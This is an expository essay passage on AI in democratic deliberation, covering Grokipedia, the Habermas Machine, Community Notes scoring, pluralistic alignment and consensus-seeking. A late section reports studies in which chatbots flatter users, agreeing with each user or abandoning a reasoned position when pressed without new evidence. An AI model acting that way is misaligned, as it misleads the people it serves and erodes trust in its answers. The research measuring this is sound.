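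Even if models were easier to interpret, ideology would remain a worry, because someone would still choose what they learn and which instructions they follow. *Who Checks the Fact-Checkers?* therefore favours a system in which many human intermediaries pass knowledge to the public and contest one another's claims, rather than a centralised one that treats AI as the superior source. Competition between chatbots could serve a similar purpose, but less well than one might expect from the number of companies, because their models make many of the same errors.

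### How two encyclopedias settle a disputed sentence

Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by its chatbot Grok, in October 2025. It covers many of the same subjects as Wikipedia, which volunteers write, so the two show how differently a model and people can handle a dispute.

Suppose Wikipedia's article on a minister contains the sentence "She accepted payments from an oil company." An editor who doubts it can delete it, and another can put it back. Under Wikipedia's rules, they should then go to the article's discussion page and argue about whether reliable published sources support it. If they cannot agree, they can invite other editors to comment, and an editor who took no part may sum up the result. That editor is supposed to weigh the arguments instead of just counting votes. The site keeps the discussion and almost every earlier version of the article,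 so anyone can see who changed the sentence and reopen the matter when new evidence appears.

When Grokipedia launched, readers could report errors but could not edit articles. The following month, xAI began letting them propose changes. Grok, the system that wrote the articles, decided which changes to accept, and other readers had no equal say in the decision.

In 2025 the researchers Hal Triedman and Alexios Mantzarlis compared Grokipedia with Wikipedia and found that much of Grokipedia's text closely followed Wikipedia's. Grokipedia therefore relied on the results of discussions among Wikipedia's editors. The two differed more in articles about elected officials and controversial topics, and Grokipedia cited many more sources that Wikipedia's editors consider unreliable. These differences don't necessarily make Grokipedia's articles worse, and Wikipedia's editors can be wrong about a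 source. But readers can usually find the editors' argument for rejecting a source and challenge it.

A small, unrepresentative group of editors does much of the work on Wikipedia, and a stubborn editor can win because the others give up. Grokipedia could copy the best parts of Wikipedia's procedure by publishing complete histories, letting readers answer one another, and giving someone other than Grok the final decision. The two sites differ mostly because of how their owners chose to run them.

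### What chatbots may do to the debate itself

So far, the comparison has taken public debate as given. Coeckelbergh (2025), in *LLMs, Truth, and Democracy*, asks how it may change once many people get their information from language models. He describes five risks:

- People believe false statements, whether a model invented them or somebody used it to spread them.
- So much misinformation circulates that people can no longer tell what is true.
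- People hear only views like their own and stop revising their beliefs.
- People stop caring about the truth, as they think machines already have.
- Models learn increasingly from past text and from one another's output, so that their answers lose touch with the present.

How much this matters depends on what democracy requires. In the economist Joseph Schumpeter's minimal view, citizens only have to choose between competing leaders. In deliberative theories such as Habermas's, they have to reason together about common problems, which they can hardly do without shared facts or a willingness to change their minds. Coeckelbergh had already argued in *Democracy, epistemic agency, and AI* (2022) that AI threatens citizens' control over what they believe, and therefore their ability to take part in politics.

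Coeckelbergh accepts that democracies struggled with truth long before language models. Some of the risks he describes would have opposite effects. People could separate into groups with different beliefs, or they could come to hold the same beliefs if millions of them consult a few similar models. Wachter and colleagues fear that chatbots will make knowledge more uniform. Both effects could happen at once if chatbots agree with each user about politics but repeat the same mistakes about history to everyone. Coeckelbergh's claim that developers do not design models for truth overlooks training that rewards correct answers.

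The fifth risk is the most distinctive, because it arises even if every answer is true. Coeckelbergh calls it "epistemic incest", drawing on the media scholar John Wihbey, who worries that AI systems will keep returning people to past ideas and preferences. Suppose that residents of a town have recently begun to fear flooding but have not yet written much about it. A model that summarises the town's concerns from old documents may leave flooding out. If officials then publish the summary and developers train the next model on it, the omission will carry over.

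Training on model output does not always cause this. Developers can keep only output that passes a check, and a correct new proof adds a truth that no earlier text contained. Search tools also bring in recent news. Neither method captures what the residents have not yet said, so somebody still has to ask them. An AI mediator could do this, but the new information would come from the residents.

Hila describes a related danger that grows as chatbots become more reliable. People who can count on a right answer have less reason to understand why it is right. If enough of them stop working through the reasons, fewer people will be able to notice when an accepted answer is wrong. Yet people have always relied on experts and reference books for most of what they know, and they could spend the time they save on questions that are still open. Hila and Coeckelbergh argue that such harms may happen,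 but they don't measure how far they have happened.

Coeckelbergh recommends research into rules for truthful AI, regulation of AI companies, good journalism, and education about the limits of language models. Regulation can make companies disclose how they train their models, and education can teach people to question a model's answers. Journalism is the best remedy for the loop he fears, because a reporter who interviews the residents about flooding adds information that no model could have learned from the existing record.

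## What machines can do inside a public debate

Suppose a town has to decide whether to build a flood wall. A chatbot could participate in the debate by posting its own arguments on the council's website. It could mediate by reading what residents wrote and drafting a statement they might all accept. Software could also count opinions, using residents' ratings to choose which comments to display. Participating requires making claims and mediating requires interpreting other people's claims, but counting requires only a rule for adding up ratings.

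### A chatbot as a participant

At a meeting, a resident says, "The river has flooded four times since 2000. We owe it to the people on Mill Street to build the wall. I'm frightened every time it rains." According to Habermas, people who speak to reach an understanding raise three validity claims: that what they say is true, that it is right by norms others could accept, and that they mean it. Listeners can challenge any of these claims, and the speaker then has to make good on it, or "redeem" it. The resident could point to the river records, argue about what neighbours owe each other, and show that she is really afraid by keeping sandbags at her door.

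A chatbot can output the same three sentences. But *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models* (Monti, 2026) argues that it cannot raise the claims as the resident does, because each claim depends on a relation to what Habermas calls the lifeworld, the world people share in everyday life. The resident has seen the river, lives among the people on Mill Street, and has feelings that her behaviour can confirm or contradict. The chatbot has only text written by people who have such relations.

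This argument is weakest for truth. Few residents have measured the river themselves, and a chatbot with a search tool can link to the records they rely on. Anyone who doubts the figure can check it, whether a person or a chatbot stated it. People can also judge a chatbot's argument about fairness on its merits. But Habermas holds that a norm is valid only if everyone could approve it as participants in a debate, and a chatbot's approval adds nothing because it won't pay for the wall or live behind it. Sincerity is even harder to establish, because tests such as MASK can compare "I think the wall would hold" with what a model otherwise treats as true, but nobody knows how to check a chatbot's claim to be frightened.

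*AI Enters Public Discourse* (Monti, 2024) describes language models as authors that contribute to discourse without being communicative agents. They write new text, but their ability to make claims comes from the people whose claims they learned from. This seems a sensible way to treat them in a debate. If a chatbot produces the argument that the wall would push floodwater into the next village, the residents should consider it, because it may be correct. But they don't have to persuade the chatbot or compromise with it.

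Monti thinks the people who develop, use and spread these systems share a responsibility to disclose when AI wrote a text and to check its claims. If a chatbot cannot take responsibility for a paragraph it writes, the resident who posts it should. Disclosure also helps the council interpret the letters it receives. If one resident uses a chatbot to send a thousand differently worded letters against the wall, the letters may contain some new arguments, but they show only that one person opposes it.

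In a later article, Monti also worries about vocabulary, because chatbots supply words that people use to work out what they want. If a popular model always described moving houses away from the river as "abandonment", residents who used it to draft letters might stop thinking of the move as a reasonable option. Newspapers also influence readers this way, but a chatbot does so in a private conversation, where other residents cannot object to the word.

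### The Habermas Machine as a mediator

The best-known test of an AI mediator comes from Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. They named their system the Habermas Machine, after Habermas's idea that people who debate under ideal conditions will come to agree. It works in five steps:

1. Each member of a small group, usually five people, privately writes a short opinion on a question such as "Should we lower the voting age to 16?"
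2. A language model drafts many possible group statements.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts. The system treats these predictions as votes and holds a ranked-choice election to select the best drafts.
4. The members rank the selected drafts themselves and write criticisms of the winner.
5. The system uses the criticisms to draft revised statements, and the members rank those.

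In total, 5,734 people in the United Kingdom took part in the experiments. To compare the system with human mediators, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and picked one member of each at random to mediate. These mediators received training and a bonus for each statement that the group preferred, but they were not professionals. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human's 56% of the time. The machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words against 105, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length.

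The process also left groups less divided. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the shares of members on each side, so a group split 80% to 20% scores 60 points. Scores rose by about eight points on average. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Agreement did not change in groups whose members only read and rated one another's opinions. Opinions converged in much the same way when a human mediator's statement won, so the effect may come from this kind of mediation and not from AI in particular.

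Members with minority opinions made up 29% of participants on average, and their opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statements. After the round of criticism, that weight rose to 36%. But members' own views moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority.

### Later tests and criticisms

The participants never spoke to each other. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* argues that AI should strengthen the human relationships in a debate, which private exchanges with a machine can hardly do. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) says the method's main promise is its speed and its ability to serve large groups. But with a thousand residents, a system that seeks the widest endorsement might produce a short, bland statement. The paper suggests dividing them into a hundred tables of ten, finding a statement for each table, and then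 combining the tables in stages, so that residents can see what happened to their views at each stage. It also warns that the system may predict votes less accurately for people who write in non-standard English, so the simulated election could misrepresent their preferences.

Other forms of AI help have had mixed results. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), groups of three discussed how to divide money between charities. Average satisfaction was 4.5 both in groups without a facilitator and in groups with either of two kinds of AI facilitator. People felt no more heard with the AI than without it. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) tested an AI system that helped people think through their views before they met. The distance between the most extreme opinions in a group then shrank by 0.56 points during discussion, compared with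 0.37 in the control groups. Over the whole experiment, though, individuals changed their minds by about the same amount in both sets of groups. Some of the change came before the discussion, and the researchers acknowledge that it could reflect either careful thought or steering by the AI.

Some critics object to making consensus the goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's argument that the Habermas Machine is based on a misreading of Habermas, who did not want people to organise debate around producing consensus. Tessler and colleagues reply to this kind of worry that a group statement can record a disagreement, and that members may endorse it as a fair summary without sharing every view in it. That is a good defence of the statements, but the system still selects them by their predicted approval.

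Lazar and Manuali (2024) argue in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy* that language models should have no part in formal democratic decisions. Where people have unequal power and deep moral disagreements, they say, a fair and transparent procedure matters in itself, and automation would remove the value of taking part. They see more promise in using models to help citizens find information, organise and hold leaders to account. Their objection is much weaker when a council uses a mediator's statement to prepare for a vote than when it adopts the statement as its decision.

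### Whether a statement that everyone accepts is more likely to be true

A compromise can be more likely to be true simply because it says less. Suppose some residents think that the wall would protect the town, and others think that letting a meadow upstream flood would do so. Give the first claim a probability of 0.5 and the second 0.4, and assume that they are independent. The statement "The wall or the meadow would protect the town" then has a probability of

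0.5 + 0.4 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7.

This compromise is more likely to be true than either claim, but it does not tell the council what to build. If the mediator instead wrote that each measure would be enough by itself, the probability that the statement is true would fall to 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. Both compromises might win everyone's approval.

The way the system chooses a statement also makes people's approval weaker evidence that the statement is true. If five residents with different views each examine an engineer's report and find no fault in it, their agreement is some evidence that the report is right. The Habermas Machine searches through many drafts for one that the same five people will like, so we should expect them to like the result whether or not it is true. The system also doesn't check facts. Tessler and colleagues accept that ill-informed opinions can lead to an ill-informed statement.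 Their virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people, chosen to represent the British population, left out the expert testimony that such assemblies usually hear.

Most of the questions they used, however, are about what a country should do. Agreement may count for more on such questions, since Habermas gave up his consensus theory for truth but not for moral norms. After the virtual assembly's discussions, the share of people who wanted to reduce the number of prisoners rose from 60% to 75%, and opinions on four of the other eight questions also showed some sign of moving in the same direction across groups. The researchers found no sign that slanted statements had caused this. The same reasons may have persuaded people in separate groups, which would be better evidence for a policy than the approval of any one statement. But Habermas's standard requires the approval of everyone concerned, including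 the prisoners and their victims, and a small group can't give that approval for them.

### How Community Notes counts opinions

Community Notes is a system for adding corrections and context to misleading posts on the social network X, formerly Twitter. If a post said that the flood wall would cost €900 million, a volunteer could propose a note linking to the council's budget of €9 million. Other volunteers rate the note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0), and a program uses these ratings to determine whether the note is shown to everyone on X.

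A simple majority would let the larger political camp decide. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, which was the system's original name, describe a model that predicts the rating that rater *u* will give to note *n*:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is how favourably people rate notes in general, and i_u is how much more generous this rater is than others. The viewpoints of the rater and the note are f_u and f_n, and their product is positive if both lean the same way and negative if they lean in opposite ways. The note's score is i_n, its general helpfulness after accounting for the other terms. The program has no data on anyone's politics. It computes the values that best fit all the ratings, and the resulting viewpoints closely match left and right.

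Two invented notes show how this works. Ten people rate each note, and eight of them find it helpful.

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning raters (f_u = −1) who found it helpful | 8 of 8 | 4 of 5 |
| Right-leaning raters (f_u = +1) who found it helpful | 0 of 2 | 4 of 5 |

If μ + i_u is 0.3 for every rater, the left-leaning raters scored note A 0.7 higher than expected, and the right-leaning raters scored it 0.3 lower. So i_n − f_n = 0.7 and i_n + f_n = −0.3, which gives i_n = 0.2 and f_n = −0.5. Both groups gave note B an average of 0.8, or 0.5 more than expected, so i_n = 0.5 and f_n = 0. The model attributes much of the support for note A to a shared viewpoint, but none of the support for note B.

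To appear on X, a note needs a score of at least 0.40 and has to pass some further checks. The program also holds scores down until there are enough ratings. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, works out that a note with *k* ratings receives

i_n = *r̄* × *k* / (*k* + 8.97),

where *r̄* is the average amount by which its ratings exceed what the rest of the equation predicts. It is as if every note began with nine extra ratings that counted for nothing. With ten ratings, note B scores only 0.5 × 10/18.97 ≈ 0.26. If later ratings follow the same pattern, it will pass 0.40 at the 36th. Note A could never get beyond 0.2.

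Under this rule, a helpful rating can disqualify a note. Suppose note B has just passed with 36 ratings, and then a very generous rater, whose expected rating was 0.7, calls it helpful. That is only 0.3 more than expected, so it lowers the score to 0.398, and the note no longer qualifies. Laprevotte proposes publishing a note when the evidence from its raters is stronger in every respect than the evidence for several notes X has already published. More support could then never count against a note, and anyone could look up the precedents. On past data, the proposed rule reproduced about three quarters of X's decisions to publish and added nearly 36,000 notes, which raters judged about as good as those that only X's rule had chosen.

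### What the score says about truth

The score measures whether people with different viewpoints find a note helpful. This is better evidence of truth than a raw vote count, because people who usually disagree are less likely to share the same mistakes. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which 97% of the notes examined on COVID-19 vaccines were entirely accurate. But a falsehood that both sides believe could still pass, and one side's resentment may keep a true note from ever appearing.

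The second kind of failure is probably common. Only about 9% of proposed notes reach the public, on average 26 hours after the post, when most of its eventual viewers have already seen it. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports simulations in which the program suppressed a substantial fraction of the helpful notes. Laprevotte reports from the same work that a coordinated 5% to 20% of raters could block the notes they targeted. Columbia Journalism Review's *As Tech Companies Further Embrace Community Notes, Tow Center Speaks to Contributors* describes what seems to be a real case. The owner of a Telegram channel asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to vote down a note that refuted one of the owner's posts. The note had already qualified as helpful but lost that status after about a day.

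Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) attribute part of the problem to the equation, which gives careful and careless raters equal influence after adjusting for viewpoint. They propose estimating from the data how well each rater responds to quality. This should make the system harder to manipulate, but it would also give some volunteers more influence than others, based on a calculation that few of them could follow.

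### Notes written by AI

Since September 2025, X has let people run AI systems that propose Community Notes. People and language models both write notes, but only people rate them, as *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) had recommended.

For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI writer on X for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 that people had written about the same set of posts. Left-leaning, neutral and right-leaning raters all gave the AI notes better ratings on average, though the difference was smallest among right-leaning raters. But 13% of the AI notes qualified as helpful, compared with 18% of the human ones, probably because X made posts available to AI writers only after enough users had flagged them, so the AI notes tended to arrive later and collect fewer ratings. When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores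 using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher, at 0.21 against 0.18.

Raters, who can also say what they liked or disliked, credited the AI notes with good sources and neutral language more often than the human notes. But among ratings that were less than fully favourable, they marked the two kinds of notes as incorrect about equally often, 24.0% of the time for AI notes and 22.6% for human ones. The AI notes' advantage therefore seems to lie more in sourcing and tone than in accuracy. Raters also called the AI notes unnecessary more often, in many cases because the system had corrected a joke as if it were a serious claim.

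Miller and colleagues, who work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI, report that their own AI writer produced 41% of the notes proposed in June 2026 and 52% of those published. Since AI writers arrived, the number of notes that qualify as helpful each day has risen by 86%. Of the posts with a published note, 42% had notes only from AI. Miller and colleagues infer that people saw those notes and felt no need to write another, though some volunteers may have stopped trying to compete with a faster writer.

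SpaceXAI trained one of the models behind this writer on what raters had found helpful before. Other models discard drafts that seem unlikely to qualify, and another deletes proposed notes that are doing badly, sometimes after only three ratings. This saves volunteers' time, and the writer now uses only 22% of all ratings. But software is also predicting the raters' verdict and removing many notes before most raters can judge them. If one political side tends to reject a certain kind of true correction, a system trained this way could learn to stop proposing it. Raters cannot approve a note they never see, so people still have to write the corrections that the system predicts will fail.

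## Whether pluralism of interpretation can be built into a system

The Habermas Machine and Community Notes are both designed to find one text that people with different views will accept. But some questions have more than one defensible answer, and a chatbot could present several of them instead of a compromise.

In 1958 the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagined a rule that forbids people to take a vehicle into a public park. In the passage that Harvard's *Legal Theory* reprints, he argues that a general word such as "vehicle" has "a core of settled meaning" and "a penumbra of debatable cases". The rule clearly bans cars, but Hart thought bicycles might belong to the penumbra. *Finding Wittgenstein* explains that, on this view, the rule's wording doesn't settle whether bicycles are prohibited, so a judge has to choose.

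Lon Fuller, replying in the same issue of the Harvard Law Review, asked whether the rule would ban a working army truck that residents wanted to mount on a pedestal as a war memorial. The truck is clearly a vehicle, yet the answer seems to depend on the rule's purpose. Fuller concluded that the language of a rule can never settle a case by itself, as Schauer (2008) explains in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*. A review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, applies Fuller's point to Hart's example of bicycles. The reviewer argues that bicycles are plainly vehicles, and that Hart may have hesitated over them only because some parks are for quiet walks and others for exercise.

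Pluralism of interpretation is the view that a text can have more than one defensible reading. For example, a rule against vehicles could be read as banning bicycles, because they are vehicles and can hit people, or as allowing them, because its purpose may be to keep out motor traffic. Other readings are still indefensible, such as that the rule allows cars or bans dogs.

### Relativism, values and kinds of truth

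A relativist might hold that "The rule bans bicycles" is true for a park warden who accepts it and false for a cyclist who does not, so neither is mistaken. A pluralist about interpretation can think that one of them is mistaken, although the arguments so far do not show which. Or the rule may leave the matter open until a court decides it. In either case, the warden and the cyclist must defend their readings by appealing to the rule's wording, its purpose and earlier decisions.

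People can also agree about what a rule means and disagree about whether it is a good one. If the council adds the words "including bicycles", the disagreement about interpretation ends, but residents who value quiet will still disagree with residents who value exercise. The two kinds of disagreement often occur together, since someone who wants a quiet park may find the stricter reading more natural.

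The philosophers Crispin Wright and Michael Lynch defend pluralism about truth itself, which holds that what makes a claim true can differ by subject. Wright suggested in 1992 that in some subjects, a claim may be true if people can justify it and could still do so however much more they learned. Lynch holds that truth always plays the same role, but that different properties can fill it. A legal claim, for example, might be true because it fits with the rest of the law. This view does not determine how many readings a rule has. Even if legal claims are true because they fit with the rest of the law, one reading of the park rule may fit best.

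### Three designs for one question

In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) describe three ways to build a system that takes account of different views. They call an answer "reasonable" if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if large parts of the population would agree with it.

- **Overton pluralism** means giving all the reasonable answers. Political scientists use "Overton window" for the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time.
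- **Steerable pluralism** means answering faithfully from a chosen perspective.
- **Distributional pluralism** means giving each answer as often as a chosen population gives it.

Suppose that 55% of readers think the park rule covers bicycles and 45% think it does not.

| Design | What a user who asks about bicycles would get |
|---|---|
| Overton | Both readings, with the reasons for each |
| Steerable, set to a cyclists' lawyer | "No. The rule is aimed at motor traffic." |
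| Distributional | "Yes" in 55 of 100 conversations and "no" in the other 45 |

Researchers can measure how far a model is from the readers' opinions by the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the differences between the two sets of shares. For a model that always answers "yes", this is

½ × (|1 − 0.55| + |0 − 0.45|) = 0.45.

This means 45 of every 100 answers would have to change for the model to match the readers. The distributional model in the table has a distance of 0. In effect, it picks a reader at random and repeats that person's opinion. That is useful to a researcher simulating a survey, but not to a cyclist at the park gate.

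A model can also match the overall result perfectly while making large errors about particular groups, as Wu and Bodhwani (2026) show in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*. Suppose half the readers are cyclists, and 30% of cyclists and 80% of the other readers think the rule covers bicycles, which makes 55% overall. A model that swaps the two groups' percentages still gets 55% overall, so its overall distance is 0, but its distance for each group is 0.5.

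### How many views an answer covers

To measure Overton pluralism, researchers first have to find out which views people hold. In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,208 people in the United States on 60 questions, such as whether to tighten gun laws. Each person answered three of the questions, rated from 1 to 5 how well eight models' answers represented their view, and voted on statements by other participants. The researchers treated people who voted alike as sharing a viewpoint. An answer covered a viewpoint if the people who held it gave an average rating of at least 4.

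A model's score is the share of viewpoints it covers, averaged over the questions. The gun question produced six viewpoints, so an answer that covered two of them would score 2/6, or 0.33. If 61% of participants held one of those two viewpoints and 5% held the other, the answer would score 0.66 on a version that weights viewpoints by popularity.

The eight models, all from 2025 or earlier, scored between 0.35 and 0.41 on the unweighted measure. Counting a viewpoint as covered if any of the eight answers covered it raised the score to only 0.69. Models that covered more viewpoints tended to be those that had seemed more politically slanted in an earlier study, although only seven models appeared in both. A bland answer from the political centre can seem neutral while representing few people. The scores may understate what the answers contained, because people may give a low rating to an answer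 that includes their view alongside ones they reject.

Models have trouble listing views accurately. *PERSPECTRA* (Nie, Omoomi and colleagues, 2026) found that they overestimate the number of distinct viewpoints in a discussion and misread concessions. A model might take "I admit that a bicycle is a vehicle, but the rule is about cars" as support for banning bicycles. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026) had models write reviews in the voices of different people. Gemini 2.5 covered 98% of the topics that human reviewers raised, but all the models covered considerably fewer of their perspectives. An answer about the park could likewise mention wheels, noise and safety without fully explaining either reading of the rule.

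Developers can train models to present a wider range of perspectives. Earlier systems combined the outputs of several models, each representing a different community. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) instead trains one small model to present several perspectives by itself.

### Why training can narrow the answers

Training on people's ratings can turn a small majority into a single answer. Suppose that raters approve of an answer about bicycles when it agrees with their own reading, and that the model answers "yes" with probability *q*. The average share of raters who approve is

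0.55*q* + 0.45(1 − *q*) = 0.45 + 0.10*q*,

which is highest when *q* is 1. Training for average approval therefore pushes the model to answer "yes" every time, although the raters are almost evenly divided. In practice, developers usually also penalise the model for moving too far from its earlier version, which preserves some variety.

Sorensen and colleagues found signs of this narrowing when they compared models' answers to multiple-choice surveys with people's, using the Jensen–Shannon distance, another measure that is 0 when two distributions match. For opinions in the United States, fine-tuning increased the distance from 0.37 to 0.53 for a version of Llama 2 and from 0.36 to 0.52 for Gemma, but only from 0.40 to 0.42 for GPT-3. On a personality test, the fine-tuned GPT-3 was closer to people than the original, but the researchers were not sure that the two versions were a matched pair.

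*From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* gives a more favourable explanation of the lost variety. On open-ended questions, fine-tuning mostly removes irrelevant or unhelpful content and combines several possible answers into one longer one. A pretrained model might answer "yes" about bicycles in one conversation and "no" in the next, while the fine-tuned model gives both readings each time. This cannot explain the survey results, though, because a model that must choose one option cannot combine several.

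### Giving raters a real choice

Ratings cannot reveal a preference for a kind of answer that raters never see. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who writes to a chatbot, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If raters see only secular replies, developers can't learn from the ratings how many people wanted a religious one.

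The researchers surveyed nationally representative samples totalling 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday requests and chose among four replies to each. One was a model's ordinary reply, and the researchers had prepared the other three, two expressing opposite values and one in between. Most of the requests contrasted secular with traditional values, or self-expression with economic and physical security. People within each country differed widely. In English, the 21 models the researchers tested almost always leaned towards secular values and self-expression. The models' replies matched the preferences of only 41% of people.

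Making the models' word choices more random did not reliably help. When models wrote four replies independently, on average only 15% of the sets included a traditional reply. When the researchers instead asked for four replies at once "that represent diverse values", the figure rose to 60%. They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of reply makes a second of the same kind less likely.

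The researchers also fine-tuned two Llama models to favour particular values. Models trained on independently written replies did little better than the originals, while those trained on the varied replies won about 70% to 90% of comparisons. GPT-4o both chose the preferred replies for training and judged the results, so the experiment shows what a model can learn from varied options but does not measure how satisfied people would be with it.

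The researchers used the same method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the five countries. About two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so developers can see how opinion divides on a single question. The comparisons are much better evidence about values than about interpretation. For example, a rater may choose "Yes, bicycles are banned" because it is clear rather than because it matches their reading of the rule. Written explanations, included for 44% of the choices, could help developers tell these reasons apart.

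### Agents that speak for people

A developer could also give every person a separate AI representative. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, tested this idea. They asked 746 people in the United States to help divide budgets for AI safety, each among four priorities. For privacy, the priorities included limits on government surveillance and personal ownership of data. Everyone tried three processes in random order:

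- **Direct discussion.** The person debated with four AI agents playing other people.
- **Pluralistic agents.** An agent interviewed the person and then took their place in the debate.
- **Single AI.** One model interviewed the person and wrote the budget itself, also taking account of four invented interviews.

On a scale from 1 to 10, people rated direct discussion 7.6, pluralistic agents 6.9 and the single AI 6.1, so using agents closed about 53% of the gap between the single AI and direct discussion. It closed 68% of the gap on a longer satisfaction questionnaire and 82% on a fairness questionnaire. No participant debated with another human, so the study cannot show how agents compare with a public meeting. When the researchers asked people to imagine that comparison, opinions split evenly.

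The researchers also ran 5,947 debates in which AI models simulated the people as well. They measured each simulated person's influence by how close the final budget came to the one that person wanted. The score was 100 minus the total variation distance between the two budgets, in percentage points. For example, if someone wants to divide the money 40, 30, 20 and 10 and the group gives each priority 25, the distance is 20 and the score is 80.

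People had more influence if they told their agents to write longer messages, to cooperate less or to state their demands in numbers. Agents that spoke later or ran on Claude Opus 5 also had more influence. In a real process, this would favour people who know how to instruct an agent or can pay for a better one. Anthis and colleagues suggest limits on how often each agent may speak, but have not tested them.

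In an earlier experiment, agents wrote policies in ordinary language. All 1,000 debates ended at the earliest possible moment because the agents already agreed and the simulated people were easily satisfied. Agents for cyclists and walkers might similarly agree on a sentence about "considerate use of the park" without resolving their disagreement about bicycles. The researchers switched to budgets because more money for one priority means less for another.

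### Keeping disagreement visible

A system can match a population's opinions perfectly without showing anyone a view they do not already hold. Suppose 100 people ask a chatbot whether the park rule covers bicycles, and 55 mention that they think it does while 45 mention that they think it does not. If the chatbot flatters users by agreeing with each of them, it answers "yes" 55 times and "no" 45 times, so the total variation distance between its answers and their opinions is 0.

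Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, argue for this reason that varied output is not enough. In their view, pluralism also depends on what happens within a conversation when people disagree. They ask for three things from a chatbot:

- **Scoping:** it marks a view as one among several.
- **Signalling:** it points out when the user's view conflicts with the evidence or with other reasonable views.
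- **Repair:** it changes its position because of a new reason, not because the user insists.

They combine these in a score for each reply to a user who pushes back without a new argument:

score = *S* × *G* × *R*

*S* is 1 if the reply includes scoping, *G* is 1 if it includes signalling, and each is 0 otherwise. *R* is 1 if the chatbot holds its position and justifies it, or changes it for a good reason. It is 0.5 if the reasons are mixed and 0 if the chatbot simply gives in. Suppose a chatbot has explained both readings of the park rule, and the user replies, "You're overcomplicating it. Just confirm that I can cycle there." If the chatbot answers, "You're right, go ahead," *R* is 0. If it explains again why the rule might cover bicycles and why others read it differently, *R* is 1. But if the user reports a sign at the gate that says "Cyclists give way to pedestrians", the chatbot should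 change its answer, because the sign is new evidence.

The researchers wrote 198 conversations of this kind and had people outside the team score the replies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved towards the user's view in 73.2% of cases, and only 18.4% of its changes of position had a good reason. Its average score was 0.21, while GPT-4o's was 0.14 on 100 of the conversations. Both models scored highest on factual claims and lowest on personal relationships, where there is usually less evidence.

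Both models are now old. The scoring is also strict, and averaging the three parts instead of multiplying them would raise Sonnet 4.5's score to 0.34. In a third of the conversations, the user's claim was broadly correct, so a model that moved towards it may have improved its answer. Still, *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* supports the main worry, reporting that models cover fewer of the views people express when a prompt reveals what the user believes.

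The steerable design needs particular care because a chatbot can flatter users while appearing to answer from their perspective. Someone who asks how a cyclists' lawyer would read the rule has chosen a perspective and knows there are others, but someone who only mentions owning a bicycle hasn't chosen one. Developers can test for flattery by asking the same question while posing as users with opposite beliefs. The chatbot should describe the same readings to every user who hasn't requested a perspective.

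### False balance and the case for range

A chatbot that always looks for several views may find them where there is only one good answer. Journalists call this false balance. An example would be a chatbot presenting "Vaccines cause autism" and "Vaccines do not cause autism" as two reasonable positions.

Sorensen and colleagues try to prevent this by separating reasonable answers from correct ones, which people can conclusively verify or an overwhelming majority accepts. But they also count an answer as reasonable if large parts of the population believe it, which could include a popular falsehood. The distributional design is worse in this respect, because if 20% of a population believed that vaccines cause autism, the model would assert it in one answer out of five. Sorensen and colleagues suggest limiting that design to reasonable answers and, in the Overton design, stating how much support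 each answer has.

It would be better to answer questions about vaccines from the evidence alone and ignore popularity. Popularity matters more for the park rule, because what "vehicle" means depends partly on how people use the word. Many questions combine the two kinds. If a resident asks whether the council should ban bicycles because they injure walkers, a chatbot can give one figure for the injuries and several views about the ban.

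Zhang (2024), in *ChatGPT as the Marketplace of Ideas*, argues that governments should not make truth the goal of rules for chatbots. In 1919 the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that the best test of truth is whether a thought can get itself accepted in the competition of the market. Zhang replies that this competition is unfair and that people judge ideas with their biases, so neither the market nor a chatbot trained on its products can guarantee the truth. Zhang would rather chatbots offer competing views, each with enough justification, and would tolerate a false statement if there were good reasons for it.

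This is a strong argument about opinions, which are Zhang's main concern. A law that required the true answer about the purpose of parks would leave officials to decide what that answer was. On factual questions, the argument's strength depends on what counts as enough justification. Kelvin had good reasons in 1897 for his estimate of the Earth's age, but a chatbot that repeated it today would have none, because later measurements refuted it. If a justification has to survive the known objections, Zhang's standard excludes most settled falsehoods too. But people want justifications to survive objections because claims with such justifications are more likely to be true, so truth remains part of the goal. Mill's defence of dissent is consistent with this, since a chatbot can report what dissenters think without presenting it as equally well supported.

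### Who decides what is reasonable

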